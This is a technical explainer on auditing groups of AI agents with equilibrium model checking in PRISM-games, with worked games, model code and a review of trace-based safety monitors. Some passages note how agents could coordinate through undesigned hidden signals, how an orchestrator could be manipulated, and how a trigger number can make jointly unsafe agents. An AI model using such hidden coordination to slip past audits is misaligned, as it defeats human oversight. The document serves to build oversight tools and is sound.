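# Model checking equilibria to audit how AI agents coordinate

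## Equilibria, stochastic games and model checking

Model checking is a computer science technique for checking whether a system has a given property, such as never entering a dangerous state. A program called a model checker takes a finite mathematical model of the system, along with the property stated in a formal logic, and examines every behaviour the model allows. Researchers have extended the technique to systems of several agents with their own goals by adding game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The extended technique works with equilibria, which are patterns of joint behaviour in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. An auditor can use it to calculate how probable good and bad outcomes are when AI agents that share a market, a network or a codebase each act in their own interest.

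Tests of single agents leave that question open. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a team of agents that shares a fixed daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent calls the service to do its task and has no reason to hold back. Together they empty the pool long before the daily reset, and all of them stall, including those that used little. Each agent would have passed a test in which it had the pool to itself. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe as a group. Their proof uses a pair in which one agent only sends a number and the other runs a dangerous program only when it receives that number.

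The obvious remedy is to run the agents together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to do this even when every agent has passed its own evaluation. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that validation should cover the joint trajectory, meaning everything the agents do as they interact, because acceptable local policies can combine into conflict or deadlock. But a test run shows only one course of events. The number of joint states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, as Reid and colleagues point out, and the same starting point can lead to different results on different runs, so a rare disaster may not turn up in the sample. Model checking avoids sampling, but it works on a model of the agents instead of the agents themselves.

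### Model checking, and what changes when agents have goals

Suppose two agents can write to the same record, and simultaneous writes corrupt it. The model consists of states (each agent is idle or writing, the record is intact or corrupted) and the possible steps between them. The property to check is that the record is never corrupted. In linear temporal logic, a standard language for such claims, this is written G ¬corrupted, where G means "always" and ¬ means "not". The checker starts with the initial state and repeatedly adds every state reachable in one more step until it finds no new ones, which must happen because the model is finite. If it finds a corrupted state, the property fails, and most checkers then print a counterexample, a concrete sequence of steps from the start to the violation. If it finds none, the property holds on every run of the model, including runs nobody thought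 to test. Other properties need more elaborate searches, and for systems that involve chance, the checker computes a probability instead of a yes or no.

Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Verification* that this notion of correctness fits badly when agents act for different owners. They grant that treating every choice open to an agent as a branch of the model is legitimate and may be useful, but it ignores the agents' reasons for choosing. Their example is eBay, where each auction has a fixed deadline and bidders therefore wait until the last possible moment. An ordinary model checker would include the late bids among all the possible runs without identifying them as the ones to expect. It would also report violations in runs that no agent has any reason to bring about.

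One way to account for goals is worst-case analysis, which computes what an agent or a group can guarantee whatever the others do. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle whose control software can always stop it safely with probability at least 0.99, regardless of other road users. Such a guarantee is strong when it is achievable, but worst-case analysis is often far too pessimistic. When several users send packets over one shared channel, a worst-case analysis of one user's delay assumes that all the others try to cause collisions, although each only wants to get its own packet through. Equilibrium analysis keeps every agent's actual goal in the model but, unlike worst-case analysis, must assume that the agents pursue the payoffs in the model and do so competently.

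### Games with a single round

The basic definitions concern games in which everyone chooses once, at the same time. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, set them out as the groundwork for PRISM-games, the model checker they develop. A normal form game is a triple (N, A, u). N = {1, …, n} is the set of players. A = A₁ × … × Aₙ is the set of joint actions, where Aᵢ contains the actions open to player i. The last part, u = (u₁, …, uₙ), gives each player a payoff function, so that uᵢ(a) measures how good the joint action a is for player i. For the two agents with the shared record, let the payoffs be these, with agent 1's first:

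| | Agent 2 writes | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 writes** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If one agent writes alone, it finishes its task and earns 3, and the other agent can build on the result and earns 1. Both earn nothing if they corrupt the record or if they both wait and miss a deadline.

A mixed strategy σᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's actions. A strategy profile σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) contains one strategy for each player, and since the players randomise independently, player i's expected payoff is

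uᵢ(σ) = Σ uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) · σ₁(a₁) · … · σₙ(aₙ),

with the sum running over all joint actions. Write σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. A best response to σ₋ᵢ is a strategy that gives player i the highest expected payoff available against it. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest:

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′.

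The record game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent writes and the other waits. Neither gains by switching, since the writer's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 and the waiting agent's from 1 to 0. In the third, each agent writes with probability 3/4. Against such an opponent, writing earns 3 × 1/4 and waiting earns 1 × 3/4, so neither agent can improve by changing its odds. Both agents write, and so corrupt the record, with probability 9/16 in this equilibrium and never in the other two. An auditor's estimate of how often agents at equilibrium corrupt the record therefore depends on which equilibrium they play.

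Some games have no equilibrium without mixed strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side with probability 1/2.

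A correlated equilibrium drops the assumption that players randomise separately. A signal draws a joint action a with probability p(a) and recommends to each player that player's part of it. The plan is an equilibrium if, for every player i, every action aᵢ that the signal may recommend and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other players' joint actions a₋ᵢ. In words: a player who knows how the signal works, and who has just received the recommendation aᵢ, cannot expect to gain by doing bᵢ.

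Suppose the two agents share a fair coin. On heads agent 1 writes and agent 2 waits, and on tails they swap roles. An agent told to write knows that the other is waiting and would lose 3 by disobeying, and an agent told to wait would lose 1. The coin is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and each agent's expected payoff is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. No pair of independent strategies can reproduce it. If the agents wrote independently with probabilities x and y, both would write with probability xy. The coin never has both write, so xy would have to be zero and one agent would never write, but under the coin each writes half the time. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) uses a coin of this sort to distinguish correlated equilibria from Nash equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, because the signal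 can draw each player's recommendation independently from that player's equilibrium strategy. A recommendation then gives no information about the other players' recommendations, and any action that a player uses with positive probability at a Nash equilibrium is already a best response, so nobody gains by disobeying.

When a game has several equilibria, an analyst needs a rule for choosing one. A welfare-optimal equilibrium has the highest sum of payoffs among the equilibria under consideration. A fair equilibrium has the smallest difference between the players' payoffs. In the record game, the Nash equilibria with a single writer are welfare-optimal, with a sum of 4. The fair Nash equilibrium is the one where both agents write with probability 3/4, which gives each a payoff of 3/4. Fairness in this sense depends only on the gap between payoffs, so an equilibrium that is equally bad for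 everyone can be fair, and here the fair equilibrium is also the one that corrupts the record. The shared coin has a payoff sum of 4 and no gap.

Real agents will seldom play an exact equilibrium, so measuring how far they are from one is more useful than only checking whether they have reached it. A player's deviation gain is the most it could add to its expected payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose agent 1 writes with probability 0.9 and agent 2 writes with probability 0.5. Agent 1's expected payoff is 1.4, and it could get 1.5 by always writing, so its deviation gain is 0.1. Agent 2's expected payoff is 0.6, and it could get 0.9 by always waiting, so its deviation gain is 0.3. A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player's deviation gain exceeds ε, so the smallest ε for which this profile qualifies is 0.3.

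### Games that unfold over time

Pools of credits run down and auctions approach their deadlines, so a single round rarely suffices. The model for repeated simultaneous choice is the concurrent stochastic game, a tuple

G = (N, S, S̄, A, Δ, δ, AP, L).

Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate it with two users of a wireless channel, each of whom has one message and enough energy for one transmission. Part by part:

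- N is the set of players, here the two users.
- S is a finite set of states. A state records, for each user, whether the message has gone out and whether any energy remains.
- S̄ is the set of initial states: neither message sent, both batteries charged.
- A is the set of joint actions. Each user can transmit or wait, and the definition adds an idle action for players who have nothing to choose.
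- Δ lists the actions available in each state. A user without energy cannot transmit.
- δ gives the probabilities of the next state. If the game is in state s and the players choose the joint action a, it moves to s′ with probability δ(s, a)(s′). A lone transmission always succeeds, and simultaneous ones succeed with probability q.
- AP is a list of basic facts, such as "user 1 has sent", and L states which of them hold in which state. Properties refer to these facts.

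If only one player ever has a choice, the game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker under uncertainty. Evaluating one agent while all the others follow a fixed script is this special case.

A strategy now maps every finite history of the game to a probability distribution over the actions available at that point. The payoff Xᵢ assigns a number to each complete run, such as the total reward collected along it, or 1 if the run reaches player i's goal and 0 if it does not. The probability of a finite run is the product, over its steps, of the probabilities with which the players choose their actions and the probability that δ assigns to the next state. A profile σ therefore determines each player i's expected payoff from each state s, written Eᵢ(σ, s).

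Changing the payoffs can change the equilibria even when the channel, the batteries and the available actions stay the same. If each of the two wireless users wants its message to get through, the game has two welfare-optimal equilibria, in which one user or the other goes first and both messages arrive with certainty. If each wants to be among the first to transmit, the only welfare-optimal equilibrium is for both to transmit at once, and each succeeds with probability q.

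Time also brings in threats. Suppose agent 1 can claim a small or a large share of a computing budget, and agent 2 can answer a large claim by accepting it or by crashing the job they share. The payoffs are (1, 3) after a small claim, (3, 1) after a large claim that agent 2 accepts, and (0, 0) after a crash. "Claim little" together with "crash if the claim is large" is a Nash equilibrium. Agent 1 would fall from 1 to 0 by claiming more, and agent 2 never has to carry out the threat. But if a large claim did come, agent 2 would lose by crashing, so the threat is not credible. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, give this weakness as the reason to prefer subgame-perfect equilibria in games with successive moves. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to be an equilibrium from every point the game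 could reach, whether or not play ever gets there, and in the example only "claim much, accept" survives. The version for PRISM-games, with a tolerance ε, reads

Eᵢ(σ, s) ≥ Eᵢ((σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ), s) − ε for every player i, every alternative strategy σᵢ′ and every state s.

The tolerance has a mathematical reason as well as a practical one. For goals without a time limit, it is an open problem whether exact equilibria always exist in these games. For all the goals the tool handles, ε-equilibria exist for every ε > 0.

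### Three audit tasks

People use "equilibrium checking" for three different jobs, and an auditor can easily take the result of one for the result of another.

Equilibrium computation takes a game and returns a strategy profile with the resulting payoffs and probabilities. For the record game, a search for a welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium would return a profile in which one agent writes and the other waits, with a corruption probability of zero. This is one way the agents could behave, and a designer who controls both can make them behave that way. The search result gives no information about the equilibrium in which both write three times in four.

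Equilibrium checking takes a game and a property and determines whether the property holds in the game's equilibria. *Rational verification* (Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021) defines two basic forms of the check. E-Nash tests whether the property holds in some Nash equilibrium, and A-Nash tests whether it holds in all of them. The property "the record is never corrupted" passes E-Nash but fails A-Nash. Brice and colleagues study a variant in which the input also includes the strategy of one player, called Leader. The check is whether Leader's objective holds under every rational response of the other players. This suits a company that controls one agent but not the agents it interacts with.

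Wooldridge and colleagues use the name Is-NE for the problem of checking whether given strategies, one for each player in a game, form an equilibrium. Each strategy needs a finite description, such as a small automaton, because it covers infinitely many histories. Is-NE is the problem to solve for agents that already exist, such as the pair above with deviation gains of 0.1 and 0.3. Agents that pass the check may still be in a harmful equilibrium. If they fail, at least one of them could gain by changing its strategy, which does not in itself make them dangerous.

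### Origins

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and Robert Aumann added correlated equilibrium in 1974. Computer scientists came to the subject through logic. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman's alternating-time temporal logic, published in full in 2002, can express what a coalition of players can achieve whatever the others do. Later researchers added probabilities and rewards. In 2016, Wooldridge and colleagues made the case for rational verification and presented a prototype, EAGLE, that checks whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a system that decides whether a temporal property holds in some or in every Nash equilibrium of a game without chance. Before version 3.0, PRISM-games handled only worst-case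 questions about turn-based games. Version 3.0, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues described in 2020, added simultaneous moves and welfare-optimal Nash equilibria for two players or coalitions. The same group added correlated and fair equilibria in 2022.

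## Building a game model of a group of AI agents

PRISM-games takes a written model as input, so before an auditor can use it on a group of deployed agents, someone has to decide who the players are, what the states record, which actions are available, how likely each result is and what each player's objective is. Each of these decisions leaves something out, and a bad one can change the equilibria without producing an error message.

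In the shared-tool game, two agents have two steps to finish their jobs, and both jobs need the same tool. In each step, each agent either uses the tool or waits, without knowing what the other will do. An agent that uses the tool alone finishes with probability 0.8. If both use it, each agent has a 0.2 probability of being the only one to finish, and neither finishes with probability 0.6. An agent that has finished stops. Each agent's goal is to maximise its own probability of finishing.

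The auditor is worried about collisions, steps in which both agents use the tool at once. The tool could be a build server that sometimes damages other people's files when two jobs overlap. The agents' payoffs include no penalty for that damage, so a collision lowers their payoffs only by making them less likely to finish.

### Players and coalitions

A player is anything that chooses its actions to pursue its own goal. A server that fails at random is not a player, so its failures belong in the transition probabilities. Human users are harder to classify. An auditor can treat their requests as random draws from past logs, which keeps the model small, but then no equilibrium will include a user who has learned to exploit the agents. If the requests shift whenever the agents' behaviour changes, the users are responding to it and should be modelled as players.

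PRISM-games also lets the analyst merge several players into a coalition that acts as one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues do this in a model of slotted ALOHA, a protocol in which users of a shared channel send packets in time slots and wait a random number of slots before resending a packet that failed. User 1 is one player, and users 2 and 3 together are the other, whose goal is to get both of their packets through before a deadline.

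Merging agents into one player assumes that they share a goal and coordinate perfectly. Copies of one language model running in separate sessions may have no way to agree on who goes first, even if they work for the same company and look like a natural coalition. Assuming that they coordinate can remove the risk being audited from the model. Suppose the auditor merges the two agents of the shared-tool game into one player that wants as many finished jobs as possible. One agent using the tool alone finishes a job with probability 0.8, while two using it at once finish a job with probability 0.4, so the merged player never uses the tool twice at once. The collision probability is then zero only because the auditor grouped the agents. To test a coalition, the auditor can split it again and check whether any member would gain by departing from the joint plan.

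### States

The state must record everything that affects what can happen next and everything needed to answer the safety question. In the shared-tool game, it records how many steps have passed, which agents have finished and whether a collision has occurred. The game can reach 15 states. Without the collision record, it could reach only 8 and the agents' payoffs would be the same, but the auditor could no longer tell from the state whether a collision had occurred.

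The choice of states is less obvious for language-model agents. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) models a running agent using snapshots of its progress, such as whether it has written tests and whether they passed, and possibly the contents of its memory. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) defines each state by a list of yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than some limit. A list of n facts gives at most 2ⁿ states, and domain experts rule out the impossible combinations.

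The model keeps no history beyond what its states record. Its transition probabilities can depend only on the current state, so two situations that share a state must have the same future. Suppose the tool needs a step to reset after a collision, and any use during that step fails. If the states leave out past collisions, the model has a single success rate for an agent using the tool alone. An auditor who estimates that rate from logs will get an average that is too low for agents who took turns and too high for agents who have just collided. The auditor can detect this problem by splitting the logs for each state by what happened one step earlier. If the model is good, the split should make no difference beyond chance.

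### Actions, messages and timing

Koohestani treats each tool call, such as running the test suite or searching the code, as one action. This leaves out the agents' messages to each other, which include requests, offers and threats.

Treating every possible text as an action is impractical because there are too many texts. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) shows this problem with a single model writing a single text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one from thousands. Gross and colleagues keep only the most likely tokens at each step, until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 or the list reaches a maximum length. They group all other tokens into one end state. The language model Gemma needs three tokens on average to reach 0.9. Even so, three choices per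 token allow about 3.5 billion texts of twenty tokens, and if the kept tokens carry exactly 0.9 of the probability at each step, the combined probability of those texts is only 12%.

A fixed vocabulary is more practical for messages between agents. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates coordination protocols for groups of language-model agents and checks them with TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. When a check fails, it uses the counterexample to repair the protocol. In one example, agents with laboratory roles share a mass spectrometer, modeled as a lock, and a stock of eight biological samples. The channel from the regulatory specialist to the project director carries two labels, "approval" and "conditional approval". TraceFix gives the agents no payoffs, so it does ordinary model checking and does not build a game. A vocabulary this small also hides any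 coordination that depends on wording. If the director's replies in the logs vary with the phrasing of messages that share a label, the labels are too coarse.

The modeller must also choose how to represent timing. PRISM's developers list three classes of game that the tool supports. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state, and it knows what the others have already done. In a concurrent game, each player chooses without knowing the others' current choices, even if they don't all act at exactly the same moment. Probabilistic timed games are turn-based and add clocks, for systems in which delays matter. In the record game from the previous section, if agent 2 could see whether agent 1 was writing, it would wait whenever agent 1 wrote, and the equilibrium that corrupts the record nine times in sixteen would disappear. An auditor who wrongly modelled the game as turn-based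 would therefore miss that equilibrium.

### Probabilities

Some transition probabilities come from testing a component by itself. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, recommend running a tool on examples with known answers, counting the failures and using an upper confidence limit on the failure rate instead of the observed rate. If a tool never fails in 100 trials, the 95% limit is still about 3%.

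The probabilities of single events do not determine how often those events happen together. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of two messages that a classifier judges sensitive with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. If the two judgements are independent, at least one message is sensitive with probability 0.59. If they are correlated, that probability can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70. Their method computes a safe upper bound instead of assuming independence. Their work concerns the actions of one agent, but the problem is worse in a game, where simultaneous actions are central. In the shared-tool game, if each agent had an independent 0.2 chance of finishing when they collide, both would finish in 4% of collisions. The rules don't allow both to finish, and an auditor would have to learn this by measuring collisions rather than uses by one agent at a time.

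Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot influence how often the tools fail. In a game model, an agent that can provoke a failure should have an action for doing so. If the model represents the failure only through transition probabilities, no equilibrium can include an agent deliberately provoking it.

### Payoffs

The payoffs are the least certain part of a model of language-model agents. A programmer can read the objective of a conventional trading program in its code. A language model has a prompt stating what somebody asked for and tendencies produced by its training, but neither is a payoff function, so the auditor has to infer one. Koohestani suggests rewards such as +3 when a repair agent passes a new test and −5 when it breaks something that used to work. These numbers reflect how the analyst values the work, and evidence that the agent pursues the same rewards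 has to come from its behaviour.

A small error in an agent's estimated payoff can reverse the predicted equilibrium. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe three cars at an intersection, where car 2's path crosses the paths of the other two. A car that gets through safely earns 5, a car that yields to another earns −5, and car 2 earns −1000 if all three proceed. In the welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium, car 2 yields and the others go. To represent a reckless driver, they change the −1000 to −4.5. Crashing is now slightly better for car 2 than yielding, so the old equilibrium no longer holds, and in the new welfare-optimal one car 2 goes while both others yield. Because the switch happens at −5, an auditor would have to determine whether car 2's crash payoff is above or below −5, using logs that probably contain very few crashes.

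Multiplying one agent's payoffs by ten doesn't change the Nash equilibria, but it can change which one has the highest total payoff. The shared-tool game avoids this by using each agent's probability of finishing its job as its payoff, which puts both agents on the same scale and treats their jobs as equally important.

One check is to put the agent in a situation where only one action makes sense given the payoffs. In the last step of the shared-tool game, an unfinished agent always does better by using the tool, since waiting gives it no chance of finishing. An agent that waits anyway is not maximising its probability of finishing. Perhaps it learned to be polite in training, or misunderstood the deadline. The result may not hold for a different prompt. Gross and colleagues found that swapping words in a prompt for synonyms could change a model's output considerably, so a new system prompt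 may call for new payoffs.

### The game in the PRISM-games language

PRISM's developers publish code for a version of the wireless-channel game from the previous section. The shared-tool game needs only a few changes to that pattern:

```
csg

player p1 agent1 endplayer
player p2 agent2 endplayer

module agent1
  [use1]  t<2 & !done1 -> true;
  [wait1] true -> true;
endmodule

module agent2 = agent1 [ use1=use2, wait1=wait2, done1=done2 ] endmodule

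module tool
  done1 : bool init false;
  done2 : bool init false;
  collided : bool init false;
  [use1,wait2] true -> 0.8:(done1'=true) + 0.2:true;
  [wait1,use2] true -> 0.8:(done2'=true) + 0.2:true;
  [use1,use2]  true -> 0.2:(done1'=true)&(collided'=true)
                     + 0.2:(done2'=true)&(collided'=true)
                     + 0.6:(collided'=true);
endmodule

module steps
  t : [0..2] init 0;
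  [] t<2 -> (t'=t+1);
  [] t=2 -> true;
endmodule
```

The first line declares a concurrent stochastic game. The two player lines give each player control of one module, which consists of variables and commands. A command lists the actions that trigger it (in square brackets), a condition called the guard, and the updates with their probabilities. The first command of `agent1` allows the action `use1` only while time remains and agent 1 has not finished. Its update is `true`, which means "change nothing", because the action's effects are in the `tool` module. Agent 2 is a copy of agent 1 with the names changed.

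No player controls `tool` or `steps`. The commands in `tool` respond to pairs of actions, and a prime marks a variable's value in the next state, so `done1'=true` means that agent 1 will have finished. The command for `[use1,use2]` contains all three outcomes of a collision. The language needed this feature because in earlier versions each module had its own probabilities and the model checker multiplied them, which cannot express "one agent or the other finishes, but never both" (Santos, 2020, *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*). The empty brackets in `steps` make the counter advance whatever the players do.

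The agents' goals go into a separate query:

`<<p1:p2>>max=? (P[F<=2 done1] + P[F<=2 done2])`

`F<=2 done1` means that agent 1 finishes within two steps, and P is the probability that this happens. The colon separates players with different goals, whereas a comma would merge them into a coalition. The query is for an equilibrium with the highest sum of the two probabilities. It omits `collided` because neither agent's goal involves collisions.

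Without the guard `!done1`, a finished agent could go on using the shared tool without lowering its own payoff, and that payoff would give no reason to expect one action over another. In PRISM's wireless example, once one user has reached its goal, the solver has both users work together towards the other's goal, which is a generous assumption about real agents. The shared-tool game does not need this assumption, since a finished agent can only wait. A quick way to catch a missing guard is to have the model checker build the model and compare its number of states and transitions with a count by hand.

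### Learning a model from traces

Writing the transition probabilities by hand is slow, so several research groups now estimate them from traces, which are logs of what an agent did. Koohestani's AgentGuard records each tool call as an action that moves the agent from one state to another, and updates a Markov decision process with the observed frequencies while the agent runs. A model checker then recomputes quantities such as the maximum probability that the agent fixes a bug, which Koohestani demonstrates on RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. This maximum assumes the best possible choice of actions, so the agent's actual probability of success may be lower. The developer has to define AgentGuard's states by hand, whereas *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) constructs them automatically from the logs.

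Wang and Wei's ProbGuard learns a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choices. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ counts the observed moves from i to j, nᵢ counts all observed moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of moves out of i that the experts consider possible. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting probability zero because it never appeared in the logs. With little data it matters a lot. After 30 moves out of a state with three possible successors, a successor that never occurred still gets a probability of 1/33, about 3%.

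In tests with a household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, 40.63% of unmonitored runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. When ProbGuard added a warning to the prompt whenever the predicted probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 14.07% and completed ones to 47.74%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe runs to 2.60%, but also cut completed ones to 10.42%. The predictions are useful but rough. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 traces, and they calculate that keeping the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces in the household setting. That bound covers only sampling error, not errors caused by states that are too coarse. Differences smaller than 0.1 can change a game's equilibria, so an auditor who uses learned probabilities also has to allow for errors in them.

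AgentGuard, TriCEGAR and ProbGuard each model one agent, as do Gross and colleagues. Koohestani names stochastic games and PRISM-games as the next step for groups of agents, and *Beyond Component Testing* likewise describes monitors of the AgentGuard type as local safeguards within an agent's execution. A Markov chain mixes the agent's choices with the environment's responses. A game has to keep them apart, because an equilibrium depends on what would happen if an agent did something else, so adding a second set of logs isn't enough. Suppose the logs of the shared-tool game show two agents that always take turns. The logs contain plenty of evidence for the 0.8 but none for the 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 that apply when the agents collide. Whether an agent would gain by not taking turns depends on those three numbers, and the auditor would have to force collisions in a sandbox to measure them.

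Another shortcut is to have a language model write the formal model from a description. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, and conclude that translation into formal language is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Work on groups of agents was eligible for the review, but the review defines the verification problem for a single agent's plan. Newer models may well translate better, but a wrong translation can still be valid code, so the auditor has to read each translation.

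### Agents that see only part of the state

A strategy in a concurrent stochastic game may depend on the complete history, which in effect assumes that every player sees everything, but language-model agents see only what is in their context. After the first step of the shared-tool game, for example, the modeled agent 2 knows whether agent 1 has finished, while a real agent might know only that the tool is free. An equilibrium could then require the real agent to act differently in two situations that it can't tell apart. Before trusting such a strategy, the auditor should check that the agent receives the information the strategy uses.

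Neuro-symbolic games address part of this problem. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) defines games between two agents that observe their surroundings through neural networks and choose actions by conventional rules. The surroundings can vary continuously, as positions and speeds do. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the approach to Nash and correlated equilibria over a fixed number of steps.

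Kwiatkowska and colleagues summarise the main example, in which two aircraft use a neural collision-avoidance system. Every second, the system takes in the relative altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". Each pilot then picks an acceleration, and a pilot who ignores the advice tends to trust the system less afterwards. When both pilots try to increase their vertical distance, equilibrium strategies bring the aircraft to a safe separation sooner than a worst-case analysis would suggest.

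This work covers systems with several agents, but those agents are quite different from language-model agents. In the aircraft example, the networks take four numbers as input and produce an advisory, and the solver chooses the action, whereas in a language-model agent the same network reads the situation and decides what to do. The algorithms for worst-case questions assume that each player can observe the full state. As of 2022, the software consisted of prototypes built on parts of PRISM-games.

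## Choosing the type of equilibrium and the rule for picking one

A game model often has several equilibria, so an auditor who wants one prediction has to specify which one the model checker should return. The auditor chooses a type of equilibrium, Nash or correlated, and a rule for selecting among the equilibria of that type. PRISM-games can select either the equilibrium with the highest sum of payoffs (welfare-optimal) or the one with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest players' payoffs (fair). The logic that Kwiatkowska and colleagues introduced in 2022 lets the user write both choices into the query. Different choices can give very different answers for the same model, and each choice rests on an assumption about the agents that the auditor should be able to defend.

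### What each type assumes about the agents

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent randomises independently and learns nothing about what the others are choosing at that moment. This reasonably describes agents that different companies run on separate systems, though real agents may never reach such an equilibrium.

A correlated equilibrium needs a source outside the agents that draws a joint action and sends each agent its part. The agents must know the probabilities the source uses and believe that it follows them. Some plans also require that no agent can see what the source sent the others. At least three things could serve as this source for AI agents.

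A scheduler is an ordinary program that hands out time slots or turns. It is the easiest source to trust, because an auditor can read its code and it has no stake in the result. If the scheduler blocks agents from acting out of turn, they have no choice to make, and the model should leave out the blocked action. If the scheduler only gives advice, which the agents can ignore, the equilibrium condition matters.

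An orchestrator is an agent, often a language model, that splits up a job and assigns the parts to other agents. It can keep recommendations private by sending each agent a separate message. But it may be poor at random sampling, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it. If it has goals of its own, the auditor has to include it in the game as another player.

Shared randomness needs nobody in charge. The agents all read the same public random number and follow an agreed rule, such as "if it is even, agent 1 goes first". The drawback is that each agent can work out what the others have been told, so the agents must play a Nash equilibrium whatever the number is. Public randomness can therefore only mix Nash equilibria.

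The equilibrium condition protects against agents that disobey their signals but not against a faulty source of those signals. In the record game from the first section, if a faulty coin signalled both agents to write, they would corrupt the record by obeying. An auditor who relies on a correlated equilibrium therefore has to audit the source as well.

Agents can also condition their behaviour on a signal that nobody designed, such as the clock, a shared log file or a common random seed. An analysis limited to Nash equilibria would miss some of the behaviour such a signal can sustain. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so checking correlated equilibria is the more cautious choice when the auditor can't rule out hidden signals.

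### Three cars at an intersection

The differences are easiest to see in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' intersection example from the previous section. Each of the three cars can proceed or yield, and only car 2's path crosses the other two. If all three yield, they delay one another and each gets −10. In a crash, the car with the right of way gets −100 and a car that should have yielded gets −1000.

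| Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Payoffs (car 1, car 2, car 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| proceeds | proceeds | proceeds | −1000, −1000, −100 |
| proceeds | proceeds | yields | −1000, −100, −5 |
| proceeds | yields | proceeds | 5, −5, 5 |
| proceeds | yields | yields | 5, −5, −5 |
| yields | proceeds | proceeds | −5, −1000, −100 |
| yields | proceeds | yields | −5, 5, −5 |
| yields | yields | proceeds | −5, −5, 5 |
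| yields | yields | yields | −10, −10, −10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In one, car 2 yields and the others proceed, for payoffs of (5, −5, 5). Cars 1 and 3 would each drop to −5 by yielding, and car 2 would drop to −1000 by proceeding. In another, car 2 proceeds and the others yield, for payoffs of (−5, 5, −5). The payoffs sum to 5 in the first equilibrium and −5 in the second, so the welfare rule picks the first. This is also the welfare-optimal correlated equilibrium, so a signal cannot raise the total payoff in this game.

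In the third Nash equilibrium, car 1 always yields while cars 2 and 3 randomise. Suppose they yield with probabilities y₂ and y₃. Car 3 will only randomise if proceeding and yielding are equally good for it:

5y₂ − 100(1 − y₂) = −10y₂ − 5(1 − y₂), so y₂ = 95/110 ≈ 0.864.

The same condition for car 2 is

5y₃ − 1000(1 − y₃) = −10y₃ − 5(1 − y₃), so y₃ = 995/1010 ≈ 0.985.

Car 1 has no reason to change, because proceeding would give it about −132. The expected payoffs are roughly (−9.3, −9.9, −9.3). About 85% of the time all three cars wait, and about 0.2% of the time cars 2 and 3 crash.

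This is the fair Nash equilibrium because its gap is 0.67, while the other two each have a gap of 10. Yet every car does worse in it than in either of the others. Even Car 2, the loser in the welfare-optimal equilibrium, gets −5 there and −9.9 here. An auditor who asked for the fair Nash equilibrium, expecting a sensible compromise, would get one in which the cars are usually stuck and occasionally crash.

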